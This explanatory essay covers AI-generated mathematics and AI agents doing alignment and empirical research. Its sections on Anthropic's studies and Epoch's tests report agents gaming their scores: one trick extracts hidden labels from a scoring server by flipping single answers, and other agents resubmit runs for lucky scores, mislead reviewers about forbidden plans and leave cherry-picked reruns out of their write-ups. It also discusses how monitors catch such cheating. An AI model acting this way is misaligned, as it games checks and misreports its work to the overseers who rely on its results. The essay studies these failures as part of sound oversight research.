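OpenAI released its proof on 9 July 2026, together with a Lean version. Eleven days later Jim Geelen dated a short set of notes that he had written to clarify the argument to himself. Geelen (2026), in *OpenAI's proof of the Cycle Double Cover Theorem*, says they offer "no new insights", but they make the idea easy to follow:

1. It is enough to consider graphs with three edges at every vertex.
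2. A theorem from 1979 allows every edge to carry a nonzero label of three bits, so that the labels at each vertex add up to zero (with 1 + 1 = 0).
3. The proof turns these labels into colors. Each edge gets two of eight colors, and each color appears an even number of times at every vertex. The edges of one color therefore split into loops, and each edge lies on two loops because it has two colors.
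4. Finding the colors means solving a system of linear equations. If there were no solution, some of the equations would add up to 0 = 1, and a short counting argument shows that they can't.

Oum (2026), in *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture by OpenAI*, went further and rewrote the proof so that advanced undergraduates could learn it. He removed an arbitrary choice at each vertex and replaced some abstract algebra with a basic fact about matrices. The version of 4 August assumes only two known theorems. Oum also notes that the method never needs more than eight colors, while a conjecture that five are enough remains open. Another conjecture, which limits the number of loops, follows for most graphs with three edges at each vertex but not directly for graphs in general.

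Other mathematicians were already using the proof. *Exponentially Many Circuit Double Covers* (July 2026) cites both OpenAI's paper and Oum's. Within weeks of the announcement, there were two human accounts of the proof, a list of its consequences and at least one follow-up paper.

Sometimes the people who obtain the AI's proof also write the exposition. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, which connect every point in a network using links with the smallest total weight. The algorithm makes no random choices, and its running time is proportional to the size of the network. Earlier methods either needed randomness or were very slightly slower, and finding one that avoided both had been an open problem for decades. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the three researchers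 as saying that AI generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They carefully verified the ideas, then simplified and clarified them. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026) cited the paper by the end of that month.

This order of work seems sensible, because three people had to understand the algorithm before it reached anyone else, even though nobody had to understand it to find it.

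### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge's claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis is at the other extreme. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how far the number of primes up to n can differ from its expected value. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that Alpöge released the proof on 20 November only as Lean code, with no paper. The code is about 17.4 million lines long. Alpöge explained, according to Torres, that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost 14 years to read at 50 pages a day.

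*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes four checks that Rubinstein ran on computers at the University of Waterloo. He compiled all the files, listed the axioms that the theorems depend on, replayed everything through Lean's kernel and ran a second kernel on the 1.5 million declarations behind the theorems. Checking took about a day, and all four checks had finished without errors by 21 November.

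People also had an outline almost immediately. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components. Almost all the difficulty is in the first step, an estimate that limits certain sums over primes. Fairly standard analysis then shows that a zero to the right of the critical line (real part ½) would contradict the estimate, and a symmetry rules out zeros to the left.

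Rubinstein has started writing a readable account with the help of several AI systems. His draft had 164 pages on 21 November and 265 a day later. It reduces the hard estimate to thirteen hypotheses in classical language, but proves none of them outright. So people can explain how the estimate leads to the theorem, but the reason the estimate holds is still mostly in the Lean files. A shortened Lean proof, available by 25 November, should help, though even a short formal proof can be hard to understand.

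Aaronson expects that mathematicians will probably need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves. Rubinstein's progress might suggest they need less time, though a draft written with AI can grow quickly without a person understanding it. Lean checks the formal proof but not the prose around it, so an explanation can be wrong even when the theorem is right.

On the same day as Alpöge's release, according to Torres, Ravi Vakil posted a human-written 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo. Mathematicians could read this proof, but within hours readers using AI models had reported problems in it. At that point the only proof mathematicians could trust was the one Alpöge had released, which they could not read.

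### Whether explanation keeps up

AI has now produced far more results than there are famous expositions of them. On 8 November, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that open problems were being solved too fast for him to cover each one. The post was about an AI proof of a conjecture that he and Andris Ambainis had made in 2009. A month earlier, the day after OpenAI released several hundred results at once, Aaronson (2026) counted 372 in *The Mathocalypse* and wrote that almost no human seemed to have understood any of the proofs yet.

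One of them proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, no efficient algorithm can approximate the solution even slightly better than known algorithms do. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for much of her career, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Few others will be able to read it unaided either. It cites earlier work without saying why known obstacles don't apply, and the citations are often irrelevant. When she asked OpenAI's model Astra what a central part of the construction achieves, it had to piece the answer together from claims all over the paper. She still thinks there may be a more natural proof.

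These were first impressions from the night of the release, but other results in the release may also be hard to understand. One is a method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 steps, down from the previous record of about n^2.37. Doubling n now multiplies the work by about 4.8 instead of 5.2. Aaronson notes that the method takes a completely different approach from earlier ones, so knowing those may not help people much in understanding it.

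Still, experts can sometimes quickly get a rough idea of how a proof works. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that a matrix formula called the permanent is much harder to compute than the similar-looking determinant. A day later, Aaronson said that both proofs seem to compress something and then use diagonalization, one of the oldest techniques in the field. He could see how this gets around one well-known barrier to such proofs, but not yet how it gets around another.

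The length of the results may be a bigger problem than their number. Geelen and Oum each worked alone to write up the cycle double cover proof, so a few hundred proofs of that kind would not overwhelm the world's mathematicians. But the quick expositions cover proofs that fit into a few pages, and famous problems attract the best expositors. These expositions are weak evidence about whether people could explain a 250,000-page argument or the 300th most interesting result in a batch. Williamson's worry seems justified in those cases, at least for now.

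The delay does less harm here than it would in most research. Lean has already confirmed that the theorem is true, so mathematicians don't have to accept it on trust and can use it while they wait for an explanation. Conclusions drawn from experiments can't be checked this way.

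## AI agents improving one research score

For some experimental questions, a single number can show which method works best. In two studies Anthropic published in 2026, AI agents did the research and such a number determined the winner.

The earlier study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, concerns an open problem in alignment research, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. People may have to train models more capable than themselves, and those models would then learn from teachers who make mistakes. Wen and colleagues study a small version of this problem, with a weak model in place of the human teacher.

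### A strong student with a weak teacher

In the main task, a model has to choose the better of two chatbot responses. The experiment has four steps:

1. A small model with half a billion parameters trains on examples with correct labels and becomes the teacher.
2. The teacher labels new examples and gets some of them wrong.
3. A stronger model with 4 billion parameters, the student, trains with the teacher's labels and never sees the correct ones.
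4. The researchers test the student on separate examples for which they know the right answers.

The danger is that the student learns the teacher's mistakes along with everything else. The score measures how well a training method avoids this:

performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

The ceiling is the strong model's performance when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% of the test right, the student 75%, and the ceiling is 80%, the student has gained 15 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling, so the score is 0.75. EleutherAI, a research group that has also worked on this problem, points out that a student that imitates its teacher perfectly, including its mistakes, scores 0.

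Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. In the example, that would correspond to the student improving from 60% to 64.6%.

Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each worked in its own isolated computing environment, and they shared a forum for findings and a store for code. The environments contained no correct labels, but an agent could send its student's predictions to a remote server for scoring as often as it liked. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, explains that the team gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the data, and left the rest to the agents. After five more days and 800 agent-hours, they had reached 0.97, which would be 79.4% in the example. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

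The comparison somewhat favors the agents. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total, and they were tuning known methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents also started with the humans' code. Still, the difference between 0.23 and 0.97 is very large, and a team that wanted a better method would probably not care that the comparison was uneven.

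These are research agents, because they chose their own ideas and experiments and interpreted the results. During development, Wen and colleagues found that the agents did worse with a fixed workflow. With more freedom, the agents tested the assumption behind an idea with little compute before starting a full training run. The team also preferred agents to an evolutionary search, which uses only each method's score. If training fails because one setting is too high, such a search may discard the whole approach, while an agent can read the training log, fix the setting and try again. Wen and colleagues didn't test these impressions at full scale, but they fit the results from Glia, whose agents found a better routing rule after taking measurements to learn why requests were slow.

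### Trying the methods elsewhere

The researchers applied two of the agents' methods to new datasets, where a model has to judge whether a math answer or a piece of code is correct. They could adjust the settings but not change the methods. The better one scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, which Anthropic says is still double the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on math but worsened performance on code.

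Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. It gained half a point, which is within the noise. The full report identifies it as a method that had scored 0.78, although Anthropic's summary and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* both describe it as the agents' most effective method. The test therefore gives little evidence about how the 0.97 method would have done. Wen and colleagues suspect they set the test up badly, since they tried only one simple way of asking the model for its preferences.

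The researchers can explain both failures. The method that failed on code depends heavily on the strong model's judgments before any training, which are much less accurate for code than for math. In the Sonnet 4 test, the untrained model's preferences were again too weak to correct the labels. Anyone who wants to use such a method now knows to check the untrained model's judgments first. But the researchers seem to have worked this out after the failures, and they couldn't have seen it from the score on the original data.

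### Could people follow the winning ideas?

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in pseudocode, which is simplified code for human readers. The simplest method scored 0.68. It first trains the student on the half of the examples that the teacher is most confident about, then trains it more gently on all of them. The idea is that confident labels are more likely to be right, so the student should learn from them first.

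A method that scored 0.93 is harder to follow but still makes sense. If a model prefers response A to response B, it should still prefer A when their order is swapped. After some ordinary training, the method makes small random changes to the student and moves towards those that make it more confident and more consistent in this way. This step requires no labels, but a model that always preferred the longer response would be perfectly consistent too, so the method still needs the teacher's labels to start the student off in the right direction. It then combines the predictions of 16 students.

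None of the five has the record score of 0.97. But Wen and colleagues say that all the ideas are understandable so far, and that understanding and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. This is the researchers' own judgment, and they did not test whether other people could predict what a method would do. Their judgment is plausible because the agents built their methods from techniques that specialists know.

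The agents also did some of the explaining. They usually ran ablation studies, which remove one part of a method at a time to see whether it matters, and dropped the parts that didn't help. The methods grew more complex at first, then stopped growing more complex while the scores kept improving. In the bin-packing case, people had to find the useless branches in c12 themselves, but here the agents did much of that pruning. This saves people time but makes them rely on the agents' experiments to know which parts matter.

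### Cheating on a score

The researchers had tried hard to make the datasets difficult to game. For example, correct and incorrect programs in the coding data were equally common at every level of difficulty, so difficulty alone did not predict whether a program was correct. The agents found other shortcuts. One agent ignored the teacher after noticing that the most common answer to a math problem was usually correct. In the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. They also sorted programs by which language model had probably written them, since some models made fewer mistakes.

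The agents also got correct labels out of the scoring server. Suppose an agent submits its predictions twice and changes only one answer, from A to B. If the score goes up, the correct answer is B, and if it goes down, the correct answer is A. The agents used this method to find the labels for the five examples they were least sure about.

The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions stopped the tricks only when the limit was about ten submissions for hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says the team detected the cheating and disqualified those entries, but neither account explains how people noticed each case. The team chose the chat data for the main search because it was harder to game, and kept math and code for testing the finished methods.

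Unlimited submissions also let agents try many random starting points and keep whichever scored best, so some of the 0.97 is probably luck. The 0.94 on math is good evidence that most of the 0.97 is not due to luck.

Kernel searches also exploited faults in their evaluators, but could do so only through the kernels they submitted. An agent can experiment on the evaluator itself, for example by making a submission just to reveal an answer.

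### Alien science

Wen and colleagues worry about what they call alien science. Anthropic describes a future in which models' ideas become much harder to verify, or go wrong in ways that people struggle to catch. Even a valid method might leave people with no good way to confirm or understand it. Wen and colleagues write that research would then become "merely hill-climbing", meaning that people would keep whatever raised the score. They suggest training agents to produce work that people can follow and that also scores well.

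They didn't see alien science in this stronger sense, though they call one method alien. That method, which scored 0.75, chooses training data by favoring examples whose labels fit the way the strong model already groups similar examples, then trains on the best half. People might not have thought of this combination, but it takes only a few sentences to explain. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is much closer to alien science, although mathematicians could at least check it.

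In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute give reasons to expect worse. They argue that agents may use concepts that people don't have, and make mistakes that no human would make and no reviewer would look for. They imagine an agent that names its test for hidden scheming "scheming_test.py", which could alert the model that it is being tested. That mistake is easy to fix once noticed, but a reviewer checking the statistics might not look at the file name. The researchers also expect training on human approval to leave behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch.

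### Ten alignment failures

In the August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten kinds of bad behavior to reduce in small language models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong), and obeying harmful instructions hidden in a document. Teams of five agents, now running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one behavior at a time for up to 48 hours. Every method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics chip.

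The score closely resembles performance gap recovered. On each of three to five benchmarks, the evaluator calculates how far the method has closed the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. It then takes the geometric mean, which is lower when progress is uneven. Closing 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another gives 40%, while an ordinary average would give 50%. If a method makes no progress on any one benchmark, its score is zero.

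This design fixes several weaknesses of the earlier one. An agent submits a trained model instead of a list of predictions, so it can't discover labels by changing one answer at a time. The evaluator also rejects methods that clearly damage the model's general abilities. The team withheld one benchmark from the agents, along with a different kind of test called Petri, in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behavior and then grades the worst responses.

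Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on the ten behaviors. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the unseen benchmark in all ten cases. The methods the team selected for further testing also did better on nearly all the Petri tests and kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger.

How well a method generalized depended heavily on what the agents were optimizing. Chen and colleagues had one team optimize for a single benchmark on hidden instructions. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but on two similar benchmarks that the agents hadn't seen, it closed 2.0% on one and lost 11.9% on the other. In a larger experiment on jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful), gains from optimizing for a single benchmark also carried over almost not at all. Chen and colleagues say it is hard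 to predict which benchmark will generalize well, and recommend optimizing for as many as possible.

Even with several benchmarks, a method at the top of the leaderboard may be little better than one in the middle. Petri rates behavior from 1 to 10, where higher is worse. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4 and the winner 5.7. The agents put a lot of effort into getting from the middle to the top, but this produced no measurable improvement on this test. For hidden instructions, the winner did slightly better than the middle method, scoring 2.1 against 2.5. These comparisons cover only four methods for each of two behaviors.

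With these methods, performance on a test of following instructions also fell in all ten cases, and in five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The evaluator accepted these drops because its samples were small and it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Any one drop could be chance, but drops in all ten cases probably aren't. Anthropic says in its summary that the methods worked without degrading capabilities, but another version of the report, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), more accurately describes general ability as "largely" preserved.

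Anthropic also compared the agents with 28 human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to propose a method but couldn't test and revise it. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human proposals closed 20%. But the human figure is an average over six people. The agents' best method, out of more than 150 attempts, did only 20% better than the best human one. It's hard to say who would have done better if the researchers had been able to see their scores and try again.

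In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it had closed 65% of the gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is more encouraging than the Sonnet 4 result, but the agent was optimizing the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test.

### Who read the 1,601 methods

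Together the agents proposed 1,601 methods, far more than people could rerun and inspect. Chen and colleagues therefore made each agent write a short paper before it trained anything, covering the motivation, related work, training procedure and data. The system froze the paper before the agent saw a result, so the agent couldn't invent a better reason for its method afterwards. ResearchEVO instead writes its paper after the search, about the winning program.

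The papers are readable, though some are badly named. The winning method against deception, for example, is called "Truth-Conditional Continuation Routing". It addresses a small model that answers Canberra when asked plainly for the capital of Australia, but Sydney when a document gives Sydney as the capital. The method trains the model to keep giving the answer it gives to the plain question. The training also includes pairs of nearly identical examples, one with a correct document and one with an incorrect document, so that the model can't succeed by contradicting every document. The best human proposal against deception used the same central idea.

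That approach is familiar, and the agents generally stayed close to the literature. Of their methods for sycophancy, 98% used one published technique. But a paper written before the experiment can contain only a prediction about why a method should work. Chen and colleagues don't report removing the paired examples to test whether the method worked because of them.

They did run such experiments for sycophancy, by restricting which methods agents could use throughout the search. When agents could use only ordinary training on examples, with any data they liked, the best method closed 4.5% of the gap. Letting the model learn from a copy of itself raised this to 18.7%. Without restrictions, the best result was 26.4%. In that search, agents usually also steered the model's internal activity away from sycophancy, often to make the copy a better teacher. So the training procedure seems to matter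 much more than the data. There was only one run of each kind, but this is still an explanation, and people got it by experimenting on the search instead of reading hundreds of papers.

Claude did most of the routine inspection. One monitor read each method's code to check that it followed the rules, and another compared the code with the paper. A third read the agents' full working records after the runs and flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 cases, the agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a luckier score. In ten, the training data copied a benchmark's format, and in eight, the agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan (some cases fall into more than one group). Only one of the 39, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three on its leaderboard.

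This number is small, but it includes only the cheating that the monitor found. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it found most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to mention such plans in its written reasoning, but warns that future models might not. The monitors that approved the methods ran on the same model as the researchers, so they may miss some of the same problems.

People put their own effort into the benchmarks, reading about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each candidate benchmark before accepting it. That seems a sensible use of limited time, since a bad benchmark would affect every method. It also means the people in charge knew the benchmarks much better than they knew most of the methods.

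### What a fixed score leaves to trust

If people control the score and withhold some tests from the agent, they can judge its winning method much as they would judge a narrow optimizer's output. They don't have to trust what the agent wrote, because they can run the method on new data, where an improvement that came from an accident or a trick will probably disappear. The score also protects them from exaggerated claims. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one that the agents hadn't seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, and they warn in the subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise".

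Directing an agent safely still takes more work than directing an optimizer. Anthropic's agents tried querying the scoring server to extract its labels and writing misleading descriptions for reviewers, which a program that flips pixels can't do. So people directing agents have to guard the computers, the server and the review process as well as the scoring formula.

They also have to decide how far to believe the agent's account of its research. The score shows that a method worked, but the agent chose which explanations to test and which results to share, and it reported which parts of the method mattered. Anyone who uses that account to adapt the method to a new model is trusting more than the score. (When the agents are honest and competent, of course, people learn far more from them than from an optimizer's unexplained layout.)

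Bowkis and colleagues add that tasks which look well defined contain many small judgments. An agent that tests a model for bad behavior decides what to look for, how to build the scenario and how to read an ambiguous response. Those choices affect what a result means even when the number is correct. Errors can also be shared across studies. If ten papers suggest that a model is safe but all depend on the same mistaken assumption, they provide much less evidence than ten independent papers would.

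In both of Anthropic's studies, people decided what to measure. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to eventually propose measures too, and a flaw in a proposed measure would carry over into all the research that optimizes that measure.

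## Research papers written by AI agents

When Anthropic's agents competed on a single score, people could test the winning method on new data and ignore what the agent had written about it. But most research ends in a written argument for a conclusion, and that conclusion can be wrong even if every number is right.

Suppose an agent studies whether a reading app helps students. It has test scores from two schools for 100 students who used the app and 100 who didn't. The app users averaged 74 and the others 64, so the agent concludes that the app raises scores by 10 points. The full data look like this:

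| | Used the app | Didn't use it |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger school | 80 students, average 78 | 20 students, average 80 |
| Weaker school | 20 students, average 58 | 80 students, average 60 |
| Both schools | 100 students, average 74 | 100 students, average 64 |

In each school, the app users did 2 points worse. Their overall average is higher only because most of them attend the stronger school. Anyone who reruns the agent's code will get the same averages of 74 and 64, and new students from the same schools would probably have similar ones. To catch the mistake, a reader has to know that there were two schools and notice that the paper never compares students within each one. Readers of any empirical paper depend on the author in this way, because the author chose the experiments and controls, decided what to leave out, and drew the conclusion from the results.

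### Two papers and the experts who rejected them

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had experts judge papers that AI agents wrote on questions the experts had already spent months on. They took one question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, they gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model use, computing time and internet access. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if it were a conference submission.

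One question was whether people can control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other concerned models that make predictions from tables of data. These models can become less accurate when new data differ from their training examples, and the agent had to design an alarm that would detect this without knowing the right answers.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People patched a bug in the agent software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Before the study, nine of eleven colleagues predicted that an agent would get stuck on errors it couldn't fix.

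Both reviewers nevertheless rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper on alarms, objected mainly that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none beat ordinary methods, and concluded that no internal signal would. He called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". In his experience, the signals the agent tried don't work, so the tests were probably right, but the conclusion was much too broad. He also thought the alarm the agent recommended was either identical to a published one or part of another. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data but only 0.60 on real ones.

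David Africa, who reviewed the paper on personality traits, objected to the choice of experiments. The agent had picked five traits, such as formal and cheerful, for no clear reason, and the results didn't extend to ten traits. The agent trained models on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it. A model that had only picked up the vocabulary could therefore seem to have changed its personality. Africa also wanted a control model trained on ordinary instructions, because any training might cause some of the changes.

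Checking the numbers would not have revealed these problems. Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' code and records and found no sign that the papers hid or misrepresented results. Helper agents had invented or misdescribed results five times, but the main agent caught every case. A single script reproduces all the results, and Nguyen praised his paper's honesty.

The agents had received warnings. An AI reviewer pointed out that the failure of six hand-designed statistics "does not establish no advantage", which is Nguyen's objection. The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The AI reviews listed the fatal problems among many minor ones, while the human experts knew which mattered. It's hard to tell how good the AI reviewer was, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just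 as good.

Kirgis and colleagues say that experts need days to do this kind of grading, which is one reason they studied only two papers. They spent over a hundred more hours analyzing the logs, according to the team's essay on the study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

The experts knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Africa said in passing that the agent's paper missed the point of his own, which is not necessarily a fault. But Nguyen's main objection and Africa's worry about counting words would apply whatever approach they preferred. The team also repeated the question about alarms with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw most of the same failures.

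### The training method that did very little

In a test for the research group Epoch AI, Owen and Bye found less honest write-ups when they asked agents to match a training method designed by humans. The method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

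On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it slowed training, and when Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from existing methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all.

Both agents made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. Suppose a useless method's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will then be about 1.5 points above the average, and a reader who sees only that run will think the method works.

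Owen and Bye found this by checking the submissions and reading the agents' transcripts. In its transcript, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. In its write-up, it mentioned them only in passing and only for some measurements, and Sol left them out of its write-up entirely. In their write-ups, both agents also described at length mechanisms that did little, and barely credited earlier work that their own reasoning had drawn on. Owen and Bye say that the write-ups weren't directly untrue but misled by leaving things out.

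Sol behaved better in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, where it registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. The difference may come from the tasks, since an agent that has to write a paper can finish with a negative result, while one that has to beat a baseline fails unless its score goes up. This is a guess from very few runs.

Newer models did better on Epoch's task, partly because they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. Its write-up never mentioned the method, although it had searched the starting code for "SDPO". Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, gave up after several bad results, and presented a change that contributed little as its main novelty. Neither matched the original. A later Epoch study, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six models,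 including those two, on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met its standard for employees. Those tasks cover more than research, so the result is only indirect evidence about how good the models' papers would be.

### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Two or three papers can't show how common these problems are. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 135 papers written by nine agents. Ten scientists, most connected with US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to published or recent work in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing, and set conditions that a good follow-up would have to meet. An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, then compared each paper with its code and logs.

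No paper met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. Most often, these papers described work that the agent had not done, didn't match their own code, or gave numbers that contradicted the logs. Astra's papers passed the check on 11 of the 15 problems, Sol's on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5's on 4. None of the other six agents' papers passed.

The judge was the same model as the best-performing agent, so it may have favored that agent's papers. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) regraded 30 of the papers with a judge from another company. The second judge ranked the companies' agents in the same order but passed twice as many papers. Favoritism therefore probably doesn't explain the ranking, but the figure of 114 depends a good deal on how strict the judge is.

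Alfaqeeh and colleagues also had people trace 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers back to the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files but came from a different experiment, measurement or run. For example, an agent might report one model's accuracy as another's. Searching the files for the number is the obvious automatic check, but it accepts 87–95% of these misattributed claims.

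The team therefore wrote a program that also tests whether the surrounding text refers to the right result. It certified 85 claims, and people agreed with 78 of them. But it could certify only about a quarter of all claims, and most of the rest were also traceable, so a failure to certify a number is little evidence that the number is wrong. Alfaqeeh and colleagues point out that a traceable number can also come from a bad experiment, so the program might well certify the 74 and 64 in the study of the reading app.

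### Do code and logs help reviewers?

Seeing the logs and code as well as the paper makes reviewers much more accurate, at least when the reviewers are AIs. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined two systems that write papers automatically. Both chose which experiments to report partly by looking at the results on the test data, much as Epoch's agents kept their lucky runs. An AI auditor judged whether a paper had such flaws with 51% accuracy, about chance, when it saw only the finished paper, and with 74% accuracy when it also had the logs and code.

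There seems to be no matching study of how many errors human experts find in agents' papers with and without the records. The nearest evidence comes from Litvak's *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which tested whether AI systems could find 100 errors planted in ten existing psychology papers. The best system found 71, and all of them together found 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so a system that flagged everything could have scored well. Still, omissions matter a great deal for agents' papers, because Epoch's agents misled readers mostly by leaving things out.

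Reviewers also do better when they calculate instead of just reading. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested Claude Code, a coding agent, on papers with planted errors. It found 61% of the errors in astrophysics papers with a structured procedure and 29% without one. In machine learning papers, it found 73% with the procedure and 34% without. In astrophysics, Claude Code with the procedure caught 91% of the numerical errors by writing and running small programs, but only 27% of the errors in citations.

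Human reviewers may check code less thoroughly than AI reviewers do. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. One wrote that the human reviewers were very good and that AI did better only at checking the code.

Different checks expose different mistakes. Logs show which run a number came from and how many other runs the agent discarded. Repeating an experiment with new random choices will usually expose a lucky result, though rerunning the original script may not. Neither the logs nor a repeat would have corrected Nguyen's agent, whose tests were sound. For the reading app, the code helps only if a reader notices that the data list each student's school and asks why the analysis ignores it.

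### Writing the requirements in advance

People could try to prevent such mistakes by telling the agent exactly what a sound study must contain. Lee and colleagues went far in this direction. An AI agent turned each scientist's conditions into a detailed checklist, the scientists made 112 edits, and the agents could read every condition before they started. The checklists made it possible to grade papers on questions nobody had answered yet, in about 28 minutes per paper.

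These conditions are necessary, but a paper could meet all of them and still be poor science. About half of the projects were exploratory, such as one to find where a simulation method breaks down. In those projects, the agent had to decide which experiment would answer the question, so nobody could list the right controls beforehand.

Researchers often learn what an experiment requires only by doing it. Someone could tell the agent studying the reading app to compare students within each school, but that might not be enough for the next dataset, where the more eager students might have chosen to use the app, or the two groups might have taken the test at different times of year. Nobody can list every such problem, and which ones matter depends on data that nobody has looked at yet. By contrast, a researcher can state a theorem's whole claim in a few lines of Lean before anyone has a proof.

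The personality study shows how this happens. The instructions required a way to change traits through the weights, evidence on whether traits combine independently, and at least one test of behavior that the agent hadn't trained for. The agent's paper addressed all three. Africa objected mainly to the choice of traits, the word counts and the lack of any clear use for the method. The instructions had set no requirements for these. The next instructions could include them, but only because an expert had read the first paper and found the problems.

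A supervisor doesn't give a good graduate student a complete list of requirements either, but expects the student to notice that there are two schools. So incomplete instructions are a problem mainly when the researcher has poor judgment, and Kirgis and colleagues found that judgment was one of the things their agents lacked most. Better models may need fewer instructions, but people would still have to find out whether a model's judgment is good enough. For now, that seems to require expert reviews like Nguyen's and Africa's.

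### Human papers also rest on trust

People who favor automated research can reply that readers already trust human papers, and with less information to judge them by. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. NeurIPS doesn't expect its reviewers to verify every line. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite the program statcheck, which recalculated about 250,000 statistical results in psychology and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers.

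AI may already write better peer reviews than people do. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with unusually good ones by well-paid experts and found the AI reviews better on every measure they could construct. A better review doesn't necessarily catch more errors, but the result makes it hard to treat ordinary peer review as a high standard that agents' papers fail to meet.

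Agents also leave the fuller records that Chan and colleagues described. Human researchers sometimes rerun an experiment until it gives the answer they want, but they rarely write it down. Owen and Bye could read Fable 5's admission in its transcript, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues could trace numbers because Lee and colleagues had released the files from every run.

This reply is convincing about numbers and procedures. If readers get the records, they can check an agent's calculations much more thoroughly than most human researchers'. It is less convincing about conclusions, because trust in a human paper comes from its author as well as from peer review. A human author has usually spent months with the data, can answer questions about it, and may remember an odd result that never reached the paper. When an agent does the work, there may be no person with this knowledge. The records could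 make up for some of this, though they would be less useful if an agent wrote them to mislead.

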